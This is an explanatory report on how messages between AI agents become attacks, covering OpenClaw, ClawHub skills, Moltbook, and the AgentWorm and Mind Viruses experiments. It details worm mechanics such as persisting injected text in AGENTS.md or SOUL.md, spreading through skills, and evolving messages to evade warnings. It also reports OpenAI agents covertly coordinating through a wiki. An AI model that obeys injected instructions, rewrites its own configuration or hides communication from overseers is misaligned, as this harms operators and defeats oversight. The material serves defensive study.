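# Sandboxing, skill vetting and rate limits as defences against attacks through AI agent communication

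## How does a message from one AI agent become an attack on another?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools such as a shell, a browser, files and messaging. Since early 2026, many people have run agents on their own computers, connected them to their email and calendars, and let them talk to strangers' agents. A stranger can write a message that the receiving agent treats as an order and carries out with the files, passwords and accounts of its operator, the person or organisation that runs it. If the order includes forwarding the message, the next agent is exposed in the same way.

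A sandbox is an enforced boundary around a running program that limits the files, network addresses and credentials the program can reach. Vetting means checking the add-on packages, called skills, that agents install. A rate limit caps how many actions of one kind an account, an agent or an operator may take in a given time. These defences are based on least privilege, a principle much older than language models. It means that a program should have only the authority its task needs, and only while the task needs it.

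### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent combines the model with a program that finds requests for action in that text, carries them out, and returns the results to the model, which then produces more text. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a system that plans and acts towards goals over many rounds. In that study, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six such agents, which had email accounts, a shell and a shared chat server.

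Agents act through tools that can, for example, read a file, run a shell command or send an email. They usually work inside a folder that holds the operator's project. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), such folders typically contain database passwords, cloud access tokens and API keys (the passwords that programs use with one another). These are a normal part of a software project and were not put there for the agent.

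The model retains nothing between calls, so anything the agent needs to remember has to be stored in files that the surrounding program loads again. A persistent file is a memory or configuration file that is stored this way, and whatever someone writes in it continues to affect the agent in later sessions. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the persistent files that OpenClaw, the agent framework at the centre of most of this research, used in late November 2026. AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona and its limits, and USER.md the operator's preferences, and all three load in every session. MEMORY.md, which holds long-term notes, should load only in the operator's private session and never in a group chat. Shapira and colleagues add that the agent can edit all of these files itself, including its own operating instructions. This is convenient for an operator who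 tells the agent to keep its answers short from now on and expects it to write that down.

A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, contrast skills with ordinary software libraries, which supply code for other programs to call. A skill centres on a plain-language document whose effects depend on the agent that loads it. The same text may be harmless in an agent without shell access but powerful in an agent that has it. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a skill's scripts can run directly on the operator's computer without the model ever inspecting them.

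Finally, channels are the places where agents exchange messages, such as a group chat, a forum or a direct connection between two agents. Some are open even if the operator never chose to open them. OpenClaw, for example, lets any two agents in the same installation message each other by default.

### One stream of text

Before each turn, the program combines the operating instructions, persona, memory notes, operator's request and tool results into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model processes. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces the whole problem to this step, in which everything gets "glued together". A model cannot reliably rank instructions by their origin, so it may follow either the operator's request or instructions in a stranger's forum post.

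Prompt injection is text placed in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Willison, who popularised the term in 2022, complains that people confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its maker's rules. Jailbreaking may embarrass the company that built the model, whereas prompt injection usually harms the operator, who asked for nothing improper and may not have been at the keyboard.

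Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers learned to stop that attack by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no such separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who explains that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", and that the flaw may therefore never go away the way SQL injection can. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider with no authority can coax into using its own on their behalf.

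OpenClaw wraps text from outside in boundary markers that label it as external and untrusted. But the markers are more text in the same sequence, so training can make a model likely to follow them but can't guarantee it. Models have become more reliable at this. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a public contest in 2026 with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, in which attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user, so agents may have taken harmful actions more often than these rates show. *Prompt injection* also cites success rates above 80% against leading defences once human attackers adapt to them.

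Even the low success rate poses a greater risk on a forum than in a private chat, because many agents can read the same post. If 10,000 agents read a malicious post and each independently has a 0.5% chance of obeying it, about fifty will obey.

### OpenClaw, ClawHub and Moltbook

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. It became Clawdbot in early January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. The software is free and open-source and runs on the operator's own machine, where a component called the gateway connects a model of the operator's choice to chat apps, tools, persistent files and a scheduler. Shapira and colleagues note that on a personal computer it can by default reach all local files, credentials and services, which is why they put their own agents on separate virtual machines. OpenClaw's maintainers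 assume one trusted operator per gateway and state that the software is not a security boundary between hostile users who share an agent. That assumption is reasonable for a personal assistant, but having one trusted operator gives less protection than it seems to, because an agent that takes orders only from its operator still reads web pages, emails and attachments that other people wrote.

The scheduler lets an agent act when nobody has asked it to. In early 2026, OpenClaw used a "heartbeat": every 30 minutes the gateway prompted the agent to work through a checklist in a persistent file named HEARTBEAT.md. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, from November 2026, describes how the maintainers replaced both the heartbeat and the file with ordinary scheduled jobs, each with private notes that the agent can rewrite while the job runs. A new installation still gets a check every 30 minutes unless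 the model's provider sets another interval. The agent can therefore still edit text that it also follows on a timer, which is what made HEARTBEAT.md risky.

ClawHub is OpenClaw's skill marketplace, a public registry from which operators or their agents can install skills with a single command. It was online by early January 2026, before Moltbook existed, and Clawdbot's GitHub page of 26 January listed it as a skill directory under the spelling "clawdhub". Xiong and Zhang report that it had 33,399 listings in March, 65,175 in June and 68,096 in July. They also searched the text of the June skills for signs of privileged abilities, such as running shell commands, reaching the network or handling credentials, and found at least one sign in 85% of the skills they could read. These matches show that requests for such abilities are common, but they don't prove that a given skill uses or misuses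 them. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, anyone with a sufficiently old GitHub account may publish, and the registry runs automated checks on uploads. ClawHub also hosts ready-made SOUL.md files, so an operator can install a persona written by a stranger. Agents can choose skills without a human, too. *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub was one that lets an agent find and install further skills by itself.

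Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where agents post, comment and vote while humans watch. Meta bought it on 10 March. About two weeks after launch it had over 1.5 million registered accounts, but *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) cites exposed data that linked them to only 17,000 people, or about 88 agents each. Humans can also post by sending the site the same commands an agent would. A person may therefore have written a message that appears to come from an agent, and may control many agents at once.

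Two days after Moltbook launched, Willison (2026) described the unusual way an agent joins the site in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The operator sends the agent a link to an instruction file on the Moltbook site, written in the format of a skill. Following the file, the agent downloads the skill's files into its own skills folder, registers an account, and sends the operator a link for claiming the account through a public post. The file also contains commands for reading, posting and commenting, and an entry for the agent to add to its periodic checklist. This entry instructs the agent to fetch another file from the site at intervals of four hours or more and follow the instructions in it.

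A member agent thus depends on whoever wrote the posts it reads from other agents, which could be anyone. It also depends on the site's owner, who can change the file it obeys at any time, for all members at once. Willison remarked that everyone had better hope the owner stays honest and the site isn't compromised.

It is unclear how much agents did on their own in those weeks. In February 2026, scheduled tasks often failed to run for Shapira and colleagues, and their agents mostly waited for human instructions, even after an upgrade had fixed some of the faults. When a schedule failed, an attack that relied on the agent's next scheduled visit would have been delayed until a human restarted the schedule.

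### One message in four stages

In a hypothetical example, an operator named Marta has an agent that can edit her calendar and has an account on Moltbook. A prankster posts a tip there suggesting that agents add a daily reminder to water the plants to their operators' calendars, make a habit of doing so, and recommend the habit to other agents.

First, Marta's agent makes its scheduled visit and downloads the latest posts, which adds the tip to the model's input. This happens without any action from Marta, whom the prankster has never heard of. He could also have reached her agent through an email, a group chat, a web page or a skill.

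The agent may then take the tip as an instruction. A good model will often ignore such a post, but Marta's agent has a standing order to read the forum and take part, so a post that recommends something useful looks much like part of its job. The single stream of text is harmful here because the model has to judge from the wording alone whether it is reading information or an order.

In the third stage, the agent acts with Marta's authority. It adds the reminder under her login, so the calendar service receives a valid request. Tran describes this as inheritance, meaning that whoever steers the agent gains the permissions it already had. Marta can delete the reminder when she sees it, but the problem is worse if the agent also writes the habit into AGENTS.md. The next session loads that file, where nothing distinguishes the prankster's line from Marta's own rules, and the reminder is back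 the day after she deletes it. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by the security company Irregular, describes the same danger for the old heartbeat checklist. It adds that short entries made the danger worse because they left no room for caveats that might have made a later session more cautious.

Finally, the agent passes the message on by recommending the habit in its own post, which other agents download on their next visits. The message can now spread without the prankster. An attack that each compromised agent passes on to others is called an agent worm, and researchers have built one for OpenClaw. *AgentWorm* (2026) divides the worm's life cycle into persistence, when the victim writes the attacker's text into its most trusted configuration file; execution, when it follows that text at the start of the next session; and propagation, when it sends the text to new agents.

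Many attacks need only part of this chain. An attacker who only wants one password doesn't need the persistent file or the forum post. The full chain lets an attack last longer and spread further.

It is hard to identify a defect that a programmer should fix. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) works through a similar scenario for OpenClaw and locates the danger in the combination of assembled context, tools, persistent state and automation, all of which operators want. An agent that joins Moltbook in the normal way also fetches a stranger's text, treats it as instructions, and writes part of it into a file that steers later sessions. A filter that blocked every such sequence would therefore block Moltbook too.

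### What an attacker needs

How much harm a steered agent can do depends on what its operator has connected to it. According to Willison's 2025 essay, an agent is at risk of data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker's text arrives in the untrusted content, and the agent then looks up the private data and sends it out. If the operator removes any one of the three, this kind of theft fails.

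Removing one of the three conditions is harder than it sounds. Data can leave when the agent loads an image or the user clicks a link it offers, because a web address can contain stolen data. A single tool can also supply all three conditions. Willison's example is a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub that could read strangers' public comments, open private projects and publish changes. He notes that when researchers reported such holes, vendors usually responded by blocking the agent's way of sending data out.

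An agent that joins Moltbook immediately meets two of the three conditions, because it reads strangers' posts and can post in public. The third is access to private data. Willison noticed that some early OpenClaw enthusiasts bought a separate small computer so that the agent could not ruin their main one, but then connected the agent to their private email anyway.

Marta's reminder falls outside this test because no data left her computer, yet a stranger changed her calendar. Irregular broadens each of Willison's conditions. It replaces private data with authority, which covers access to privileged systems or sensitive resources and anything the agent can do in its operator's name. It replaces untrusted content with exposure to any input an attacker can influence, including input that persists between runs. It replaces communication with action, which covers any effect on the outside world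 and any irreversible operation. An agent that can delete a folder or spend its operator's money meets these conditions even if it holds no secret worth stealing.

Irregular's wider version covers more of the harm but is harder for operators to avoid. Willison can advise people to avoid his combination because an agent that reads the web but holds no private data may still be useful. Hardly any useful agent could avoid Irregular's combination, since an assistant with no authority and no means of action is only a chatbot. Most operators therefore have to decide how much of each condition to allow and at which stage to enforce the limit.

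Vetting covers only one of the routes in. A scanner or reviewer can examine a skill before Marta's agent installs it, but that does nothing about the posts in the forum's feed. Least privilege and sandboxes act in the third stage by limiting what the agent can do. If Marta had given her agent permission only to read her calendar, the reminder would have failed whatever the agent had read, and a sandbox that kept AGENTS.md read-only would have kept the habit out of the next session. Rate limits slow the spread from agent to agent. If Moltbook lets each agent post only now and then, someone may notice the tip and remove it before it gets far. None of these defences acts on the second stage, in which the agent takes a stranger's text for an order. That stage depends on the model and on what its operator has told it.

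## What attacks through agent communication have been seen so far?

Anyone can read what agents post on a public forum, but only an agent's operator can see what it then does with its files and accounts. Moltbook therefore provides good evidence of attempted attacks but very little of successful ones. Experiments are better for studying the later stages of an attack, because researchers control the target agent and can inspect its persistent files afterwards. However, they are worse for predicting how well the same attack would work on other people's agents, which run on different models and settings.

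### Attempts on Moltbook

An attacker on a forum first has to get agents to open the right thread. *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild*, by Zenity Labs, a security company's research team, describes two lures. Posts about machine consciousness drew many agents, possibly because OpenClaw's default SOUL.md encourages an agent to think of itself as becoming someone. Another post claimed to be popular already, and agents' upvotes then made it popular. Some agents pointed out the trick in the comments.

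The most complete attack that Zenity Labs found began with a post in which an account claimed that its human operator had abused it and said it would publish the operator's cryptocurrency key in revenge. Agents drawn in by this story could move on to the account's other threads, which contained prompt injections telling them to create a skill that would transfer cryptocurrency without confirmation. An agent with access to a wallet could have lost its operator's money this way. Several agents recognised the attack and warned others, and a commenter suggested it could spread like a worm. Zenity Labs had not established who designed the attack or whether it succeeded.

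The security company Permiso found similar attempts, according to SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network*. Some messages told agents to delete their own accounts, and others promoted schemes to inflate the price of a cryptocurrency. Agents also claimed authority they didn't have and shared jailbreaking text. Permiso concluded that someone had instructed some of these agents to attack others.

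### How common the attempts were

Estimates of how much of Moltbook was hostile vary widely because researchers counted different things. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a language model to sort 228,684 posts from the site's first seventeen days and classed 18.28% as harmful. Most of these were manipulative rhetoric (12.88% of all posts), a category that 10a Labs warns may be too broad for a forum of agents. Only 1.48%, or 3,378 posts, contained explicitly malicious content, including attempts to collect passwords, instructions to install untrusted skills, and commands that would run a stranger's program on the operator's computer. A security expert reviewed these posts by hand, so 1.48% is the most reliable of the figures, but they also included ordinary misinformation, such as predictions that civilisation would collapse.

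In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) instead searched for textual patterns in 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from the first nine days. They flagged 15,915 attacks, which they put at about 4% of all content. Of these, 31.9% were social engineering (persuading the target rather than exploiting a technical flaw) and only 3.7%, about 590 cases, were prompt injection. The labels are loose, though. One post they give as an example of prompt injection describes a flaw in the site's voting system and includes a program to exploit it, which is closer to a bug report than to a disguised order.

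Other counts of prompt injection are higher. Tran cites an assessment that flagged 506 cases in the first 72 hours. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a Simula Research Laboratory count that found injections in 2.6% of content, roughly twenty times the share that Zhang and colleagues found. An agent reading Moltbook could easily come across an injection, but the counts differ too much to establish how often it would.

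Zhang and colleagues also report that attack posts scored on average six times as high as other posts (309 against 51), and conclude that the site's ranking amplified attacks. The average is weak evidence for this because, by their own figures, four posts urging agents towards autonomy or hostility account for more than half of the attack posts' total score. The voting flaw also makes the scores doubtful.

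Replies give a rough idea of how agents reacted. In the same data, 7.5% of replies to attack posts were warnings or reports, 4.9% were compliant, and 17% treated the attack as an interesting philosophical question. Most of the rest were neutral. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) is more hopeful, reporting that risky instructions were more likely than other instructions to draw replies that enforced a norm. Both findings can be true, since warnings may be more common under risky posts than harmless ones and still be a small minority of replies.

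Neither study could check what agents did after replying. Some agents may have agreed to an instruction without carrying it out, or obeyed it without posting anything. One Moltbook account tried to get around this with a post containing hidden instructions to reply with a code word. Any agent that replied with the word revealed that it followed hidden instructions, which could also help an attacker choose targets.

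### The exposed database

On 31 January 2026, three days after Moltbook launched, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Such keys are often public by design, but the database is supposed to restrict what each visitor can reach. Moltbook's database had no such restriction, so for a short time anyone could use the key to read and change everything in it, without having to lure anyone.

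Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists 1.5 million API tokens among the exposed data. Each token worked as the password to an agent's account, so a stranger could have posted as any agent on the site. The database also held 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some of these, agents had sent each other credentials for outside services, such as OpenAI API keys. An attacker could have stolen these credentials without prompt injection, by reading the exposed messages.

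Write access was more dangerous than the leaked tokens. An attacker could have added an injection to a popular post that agents already trusted, and every agent that later fetched the post would have read it. Wiz confirmed that posts could be edited by changing a live one. Moltbook's first repair protected the most sensitive tables but left posts open to editing, and the site took about three hours from the first report to fix all the vulnerabilities. Wiz reports no malicious edits but notes that the exposure casts doubt on the integrity of everything on the site during that time.

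### How much of this was people?

Much of the activity on Moltbook came from people directing agents or posting as agents. 10a Labs traced 7,179 posts to two accounts that probably belonged to one operator. The accounts posted all of them on 31 January, including 4,999 in a single minute, and some carried a prompt injection meant to collect upvotes and followers. The two accounts' output equals about a sixth of everything the company classed as harmful over seventeen days. Zhang and colleagues found another operation that posted the same cryptocurrency text 2,411 times under 136 names.

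Li tried to use the timing of posts to tell autonomous agents from those prompted by people. An agent that runs on a schedule posts at fairly even intervals, whereas one prompted by a person posts at irregular times. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. If the gaps average four hours with a standard deviation of one hour, the result is 0.25. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li takes as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li takes as a sign of human influence. The rest were unclear.

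Moltbook's shutdown after the database exposure provided a test of this method. The site was offline for about 44 hours, and operators then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This would be expected if people were prompting the irregular accounts. But irregular timing can also have technical causes. Shapira and colleagues found that OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed that month, which could make an autonomous agent look as if a person were prompting it. The 54.8% figure is therefore a rough estimate.

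The caveat weakens any claim that agents attack each other on their own initiative. It matters less to the victim, because an agent that obeys a malicious post does the same damage whether a person or another agent wrote it. It matters most for worms, which can spread by themselves only if the receiving agents read and post without a person prompting them.

### Incidents from autumn 2026

Two incidents reported in autumn 2026 resemble attacks by agents on other agents, though neither clearly was one. In the better documented incident, OpenAI's agents left more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German programming wiki, in May and June, and appear to have used them to coordinate. Researchers discovered the edits only in late August (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*). OpenAI has acknowledged this use of the wiki, according to *OpenAI's AI agents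 secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). The agents were cooperating, so this was not an attack on other agents, but it shows that agents can turn an ordinary website into a communication channel without its owner noticing for months.

The second incident involved an actual attacker. In October, the security company Symantec described an AI agent designed to carry out a whole cyberattack without human help, as Poireault reported in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026). The agent took over AI models that their owners had left exposed and used them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency, according to Markovic (2026) in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, writes that it was also "recruiting other agents". However,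 an exposed model is not necessarily an agent, and an attacker can steal its computing power without sending a message that persuades another agent to act. The evidence for the hijacking comes from one security company, and the claim that the agent recruited others comes from a single press summary.

### AgentWorm in the laboratory

Self-replicating prompts existed before OpenClaw. In 2024, researchers built an attack that made AI email assistants copy it into further emails. They called it Morris II, after a 1988 internet worm. In the Prompt Infection experiments later that year, a self-replicating prompt spread between cooperating language models.

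*AgentWorm* tested an unmodified version of OpenClaw from March 2026 rather than a simplified system. The researchers ran several agents on one computer with separate settings and no shared files, so the agents could reach each other only through a simulated chat channel. They infected the first agent themselves, then measured what the agents did without further intervention.

The infected agent could reach a new victim by three routes. It could share a link to a web page the attacker controlled, recommend a malicious skill, or send the attack's text directly and ask the victim to adopt it. If the victim hesitated, the infected agent could argue for up to eight turns per attempt, with up to three attempts in total. Each route carried one of three payloads, which told the victim to collect details about the computer, waste its processing power, or fetch further orders from the attacker's web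 address. There were 50 trials of each combination of route and payload on each of five models, or 2,250 in total.

A trial counted as a success only if the worm persisted, ran after a restart, and spread when the victim next received a harmless message. The researchers confirmed the first two steps by checking the victim's disk, so a trial in which the agent merely agreed to the request did not count.

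The worm succeeded in 63% of trials. The table shows the percentage of successful trials for each combination of model and route, each tested 150 times.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66 | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73 | 89 | 71 | 78 |
| GLM-5 | 39 | 90 | 39 | 56 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42 | 87 | 39 | 56 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37 | 53 | 31 | 40 |
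| All models | 51 | 82 | 55 | 63 |

Skill attacks had the highest success rate mainly because they also worked on the more cautious models. Minimax-M2.5 followed malicious direct messages even more often than malicious skills, but GLM-5 resisted most direct messages and web pages and still fell to 90% of the skill attacks. This is probably because installing a skill normally involves following setup instructions. An agent is therefore more likely to treat an edit to AGENTS.md as part of its task when the edit is a setup step than when another agent requests it in a chat. Instructions from a skill, which OpenClaw treats as less authoritative than AGENTS.md, thus end up in the file with the most authority over the agent. The researchers supplied the malicious skills themselves, so the 82% doesn't account for the chance that ClawHub's checks would have stopped them.

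Repeated attempts also made the worm more successful. It succeeded in about 46% of trials on the first attempt and in 63% once further attempts were included. The rate rose from 54% to 78% with DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 48% to 56% with GLM-5. A model that refuses once may therefore still comply later, and a test that allows only one attempt will understate the risk from an agent that can keep trying.

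The success rate appears to have depended on the payload, although the researchers conclude that it did not. The payload that collected details about the computer succeeded in 69% of trials, and the one that fetched remote commands succeeded in 57%. With 750 trials for each, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some infected agents spread the worm without running its payload. Kimi-K2.5 wrote the worm's text into AGENTS.md in 65% of trials but ran the payload in only 48%, because it often refused the command after the restart. It still passed the attack on in 55% of trials. An operator who watches only for harmful commands could miss such an agent. In a separate test of 90 infections, the text was still in AGENTS.md after five restarts in all 90.

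To measure how far the worm could spread, the researchers started 90 chains of infection and followed each for up to five hops, where a hop is one agent infecting the next. The chains ran on Minimax-M2.5, the easiest of the five models to infect. Chains that spread through skills averaged 4.8 hops, compared with 4.1 for web pages and 3.0 for direct messages. Agents pass on skills and web pages unchanged, but they have to write out a direct message again at each hop, and the wording drifts. An order from a coordinator gradually turned into a suggestion from a peer, which later agents were less likely to follow. The test stopped at five hops, so it didn't measure how much further the skill chains would have gone.

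The model's rewriting gives some natural protection against long chains of direct messages, but none against chains that pass on a link or the name of a skill. But if the worm depends on a shared copy, whoever hosts that copy can remove it. Deleting the skill from the marketplace would stop new infections by that route, though agents that had already changed their AGENTS.md would remain infected.

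The skill attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a framework developed separately from OpenClaw. After the researchers adapted it, the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes scans skills at installation and loads their full text only when the agent needs them, which made the attack harder.

The attacks probably succeeded more often in this experiment than they would in public. The simulated channel had little other traffic to compete for an agent's attention, and no people who might notice a strange request. The agents used OpenClaw's default settings, without the prompt rules and sandboxes that the researchers tested separately. None of the five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose models might have resisted more often. On the other hand, the researchers used fixed message templates, while a real attacker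 could adapt the wording to each model.

Later work suggests that newer systems still have the problem. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its internal system for finding weaknesses, had discovered self-replicating prompt injections. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied the injection into their own emails and files. This all happened in simulated environments, and OpenAI saw no effects outside them.

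In October, the security specialist Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated chains in which an injection enters one component and is then passed on as an ordinary work request. The next agent may check the request less strictly because it comes from a trusted agent. Antipov described the work in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (2026). The chains were a demonstration, though the Russian headline, about AI agents having learned to infect each other, could suggest an outbreak.

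### Has an agent worm spread in public?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no documented case of an agent worm spreading on a public network. *AgentWorm* projects an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, but it does so by using a mathematical model to extend laboratory rates to a larger population.

Copies of a message on a forum don't prove that it spread from agent to agent. The cryptocurrency text that appeared under 136 names on Moltbook, for example, came from one coordinated operation, with no sign that one agent had infected another. A convincing case would need evidence from the victims' own computers, such as the same text in the persistent files of agents that belong to unrelated operators. It would also need logs showing that each agent received the text from another and passed it on without a person's help. Researchers who study forum posts can't see these files and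 logs. Operators can, but they have little reason to look if the agent seems to be working normally.

The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence against small outbreaks. It is stronger evidence against a large one in Moltbook's first weeks, when several teams were collecting its posts and would probably have noticed the same attack coming from thousands of unrelated accounts. But the data that Zhang and colleagues, 10a Labs and Li analysed all end by mid-February 2026, so they would not show a later outbreak.

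## Can agents simply be told to distrust one another?

The easiest defence to add is a written warning. The operator adds a few sentences about other agents to a persistent file such as SOUL.md, and the agent keeps all its tools and permissions. A warning also acts earlier than a sandbox or a rate limit, because it can affect whether the model treats another agent's text as an instruction.

The less reliable such a warning is, the more attacks the enforced defences have to stop. If it fails once in ten thousand messages, a sandbox only has to catch rare accidents, but if it fails one time in three, the sandbox has to withstand attacks that regularly get past the model. Two studies from 2026 support opposite conclusions about how reliable these warnings are.

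### Six agents on one project

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that spread because each agent that adopts one tries to pass it on. All four researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and they tested Anthropic's models among others.

In their first experiment, six coding agents worked on a software project for 30 turns each. They shared a task queue and a workspace, and could message each other directly. The researchers wrote an idea into one agent's instructions and gave that agent only a messaging tool, so at first the idea could spread only through messages. At the end, the other five agents each had one turn to record what mattered to them before a memory wipe. A language model scored their memory files from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted only a 3, meaning clear advocacy of the idea, as infection.

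Two of the ideas, concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The other two were the dominance of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans. To find wording that spread, the researchers had the model Kimi K2.5 rewrite the starting instructions over several generations and kept the versions that infected the most agents.

The harmless ideas spread on nearly every model. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Agents that adopted it seldom did anything dangerous. Gemini agents tried to change settings on their host cloud system in only one of 20 trials, though they more often wrote scripts to preserve the idea.

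The idea also spread to far fewer agents when the network's layout let the infected agent message only one other agent, which could message the rest, because the idea usually failed at the second step. This suggests that letting only one agent talk to outsiders gives an operator some protection. But the researchers had selected the wording in the open layout, where the first agent could do most of the persuading itself. Wording selected for being passed on might spread further, and they tested this in their second experiment.

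### A chain of agents that forget

In the second experiment, agents met in pairs for ten turns each. Every new agent had its own sandbox, an empty memory file and OpenClaw's default SOUL.md. After each meeting the researchers wiped the conversation, so agents kept only the ideas they had written into a file. The infected agents then met new ones. If each meeting infects the new agent with probability *p*, an outbreak grows when every infected agent meets more than 1/*p* new agents.

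Beliefs tended to fade along the chain as agents retold them in their own words and blended them with the default persona. AgentWorm's direct messages similarly lost authority with each hop. For example, a message about the rights of AI systems no longer mentioned rights after being retold, and only the custom of passing something on remained. Messages worded to require exact copying lasted longer.

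The researchers also tested four messages that asked for actions ranging from writing a file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting the files in a user's home directory. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, at rates that stayed roughly level after the second hop. A fifth message, meant to steal secrets, never spread on Haiku 4.5 and had only some success on Gemini 3 Flash. So harmful requests spread less easily, but a destructive one could still spread if the message made it look useful.

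Most infected agents (88%) wrote the message into SOUL.md, and they infected the next agent in 55% of attempts. The rest stored it in other files and infected the next agent in only 17% of attempts, mainly because they overlooked the file or ignored it after the wipe. The danger thus comes largely from a file that the agent can edit and the framework loads as instructions.

Newer or more capable models were not always safer. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the AI supremacy message, was about as easy to infect with the action messages as the smaller Haiku 4.5. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers put the message directly into its SOUL.md. It deleted the text and warned the other agent. Agents with an empty SOUL.md were infected more easily, while agents with work to do often forgot to pass the messages on. Infection also fell substantially when the prompt described the channel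 as a social network.

That last result may help explain why the messages failed on a local copy of Moltbook. Some posts infected a first agent, but its posts mixed in too much about other topics to infect a second. Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched real Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026, a month beyond the data in the earlier studies. They found about 2,000 posts by about 400 accounts that tried to start such a chain, but no clear case of one agent infecting another that then infected a third.

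### One paragraph of warning

The researchers then added a paragraph to the SOUL.md of the agents under attack. It explained that some agents carry self-spreading ideas, and that any request to do something and pass it on is a sign of one. It told the agents to refuse such requests and help stop the spread. The researchers used the first version of this paragraph without tuning it.

With the warning in place, the four action messages stopped spreading. Some warned agents even persuaded the infected agent to clean its own SOUL.md.

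A fixed set of messages is an easy test for a defence, so the researchers also tried to evolve messages to beat the warning. They tested more than 150 over 15 generations, and the model that rewrote them could read the full conversations in which earlier versions had failed. No message spread beyond the first agent, and the most successful one they describe infected that agent only about 5% of the time.

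The warning probably worked so well because it described a request that these messages needed in order to spread. Messages that only hinted at being passed on soon died out, while those containing an open request matched the description in the warning. The warning protected individual agents less well. In a few cases, a warned agent carried out the requested action and refused only to pass the message on. That stops the outbreak, but the agent may already have deleted its operator's files.

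The evolved attacks ran only against Haiku 4.5 and covered only the four actions. They didn't start from known jailbreaks, which might persuade a model to ignore its instructions altogether. Skilled human attackers, who have beaten other leading defences in most attempts, would be a harder test.

### Written rules against AgentWorm

*AgentWorm* tested three levels of written rules taken from OpenClaw's user community. Level 1 contained general cautions, such as checking with the operator before acting externally and never running commands from untrusted content. Level 2 added that web pages, documents and other users' messages are data, not instructions. Level 3 also forbade the agent to change its own workspace files on instructions from a channel message, a web page or a skill's setup steps.

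The table shows the percentage of trials in which the worm completed its whole cycle, on four of the five models from the main experiment.

| Route | No rules | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 54 | 45 | 45 | 25 |
| Skill | 81 | 65 | 75 | 50 |
| Direct message | 59 | 55 | 40 | 35 |
| All routes | 65 | 55 | 53 | 37 |

Only Level 3 clearly helped. Each level had 60 trials, 20 for each route, so its overall rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The benefit of Level 1 could be due to chance, as could the difference between Levels 1 and 2. The researchers offer an explanation for why skill attacks did better under Level 2 than under Level 1, but the difference is 15 successes in 20 trials against 13 in 20, which may also be due to chance.

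Even the improvement from Level 3 would do little to stop an outbreak. By the 1/*p* rule, the worm grows among agents without rules if each infected agent approaches more than about 1.5 others, and Level 3 raises that threshold to about 2.7. In a busy group chat, an infected agent easily reaches more agents than that.

### Why did the results differ?

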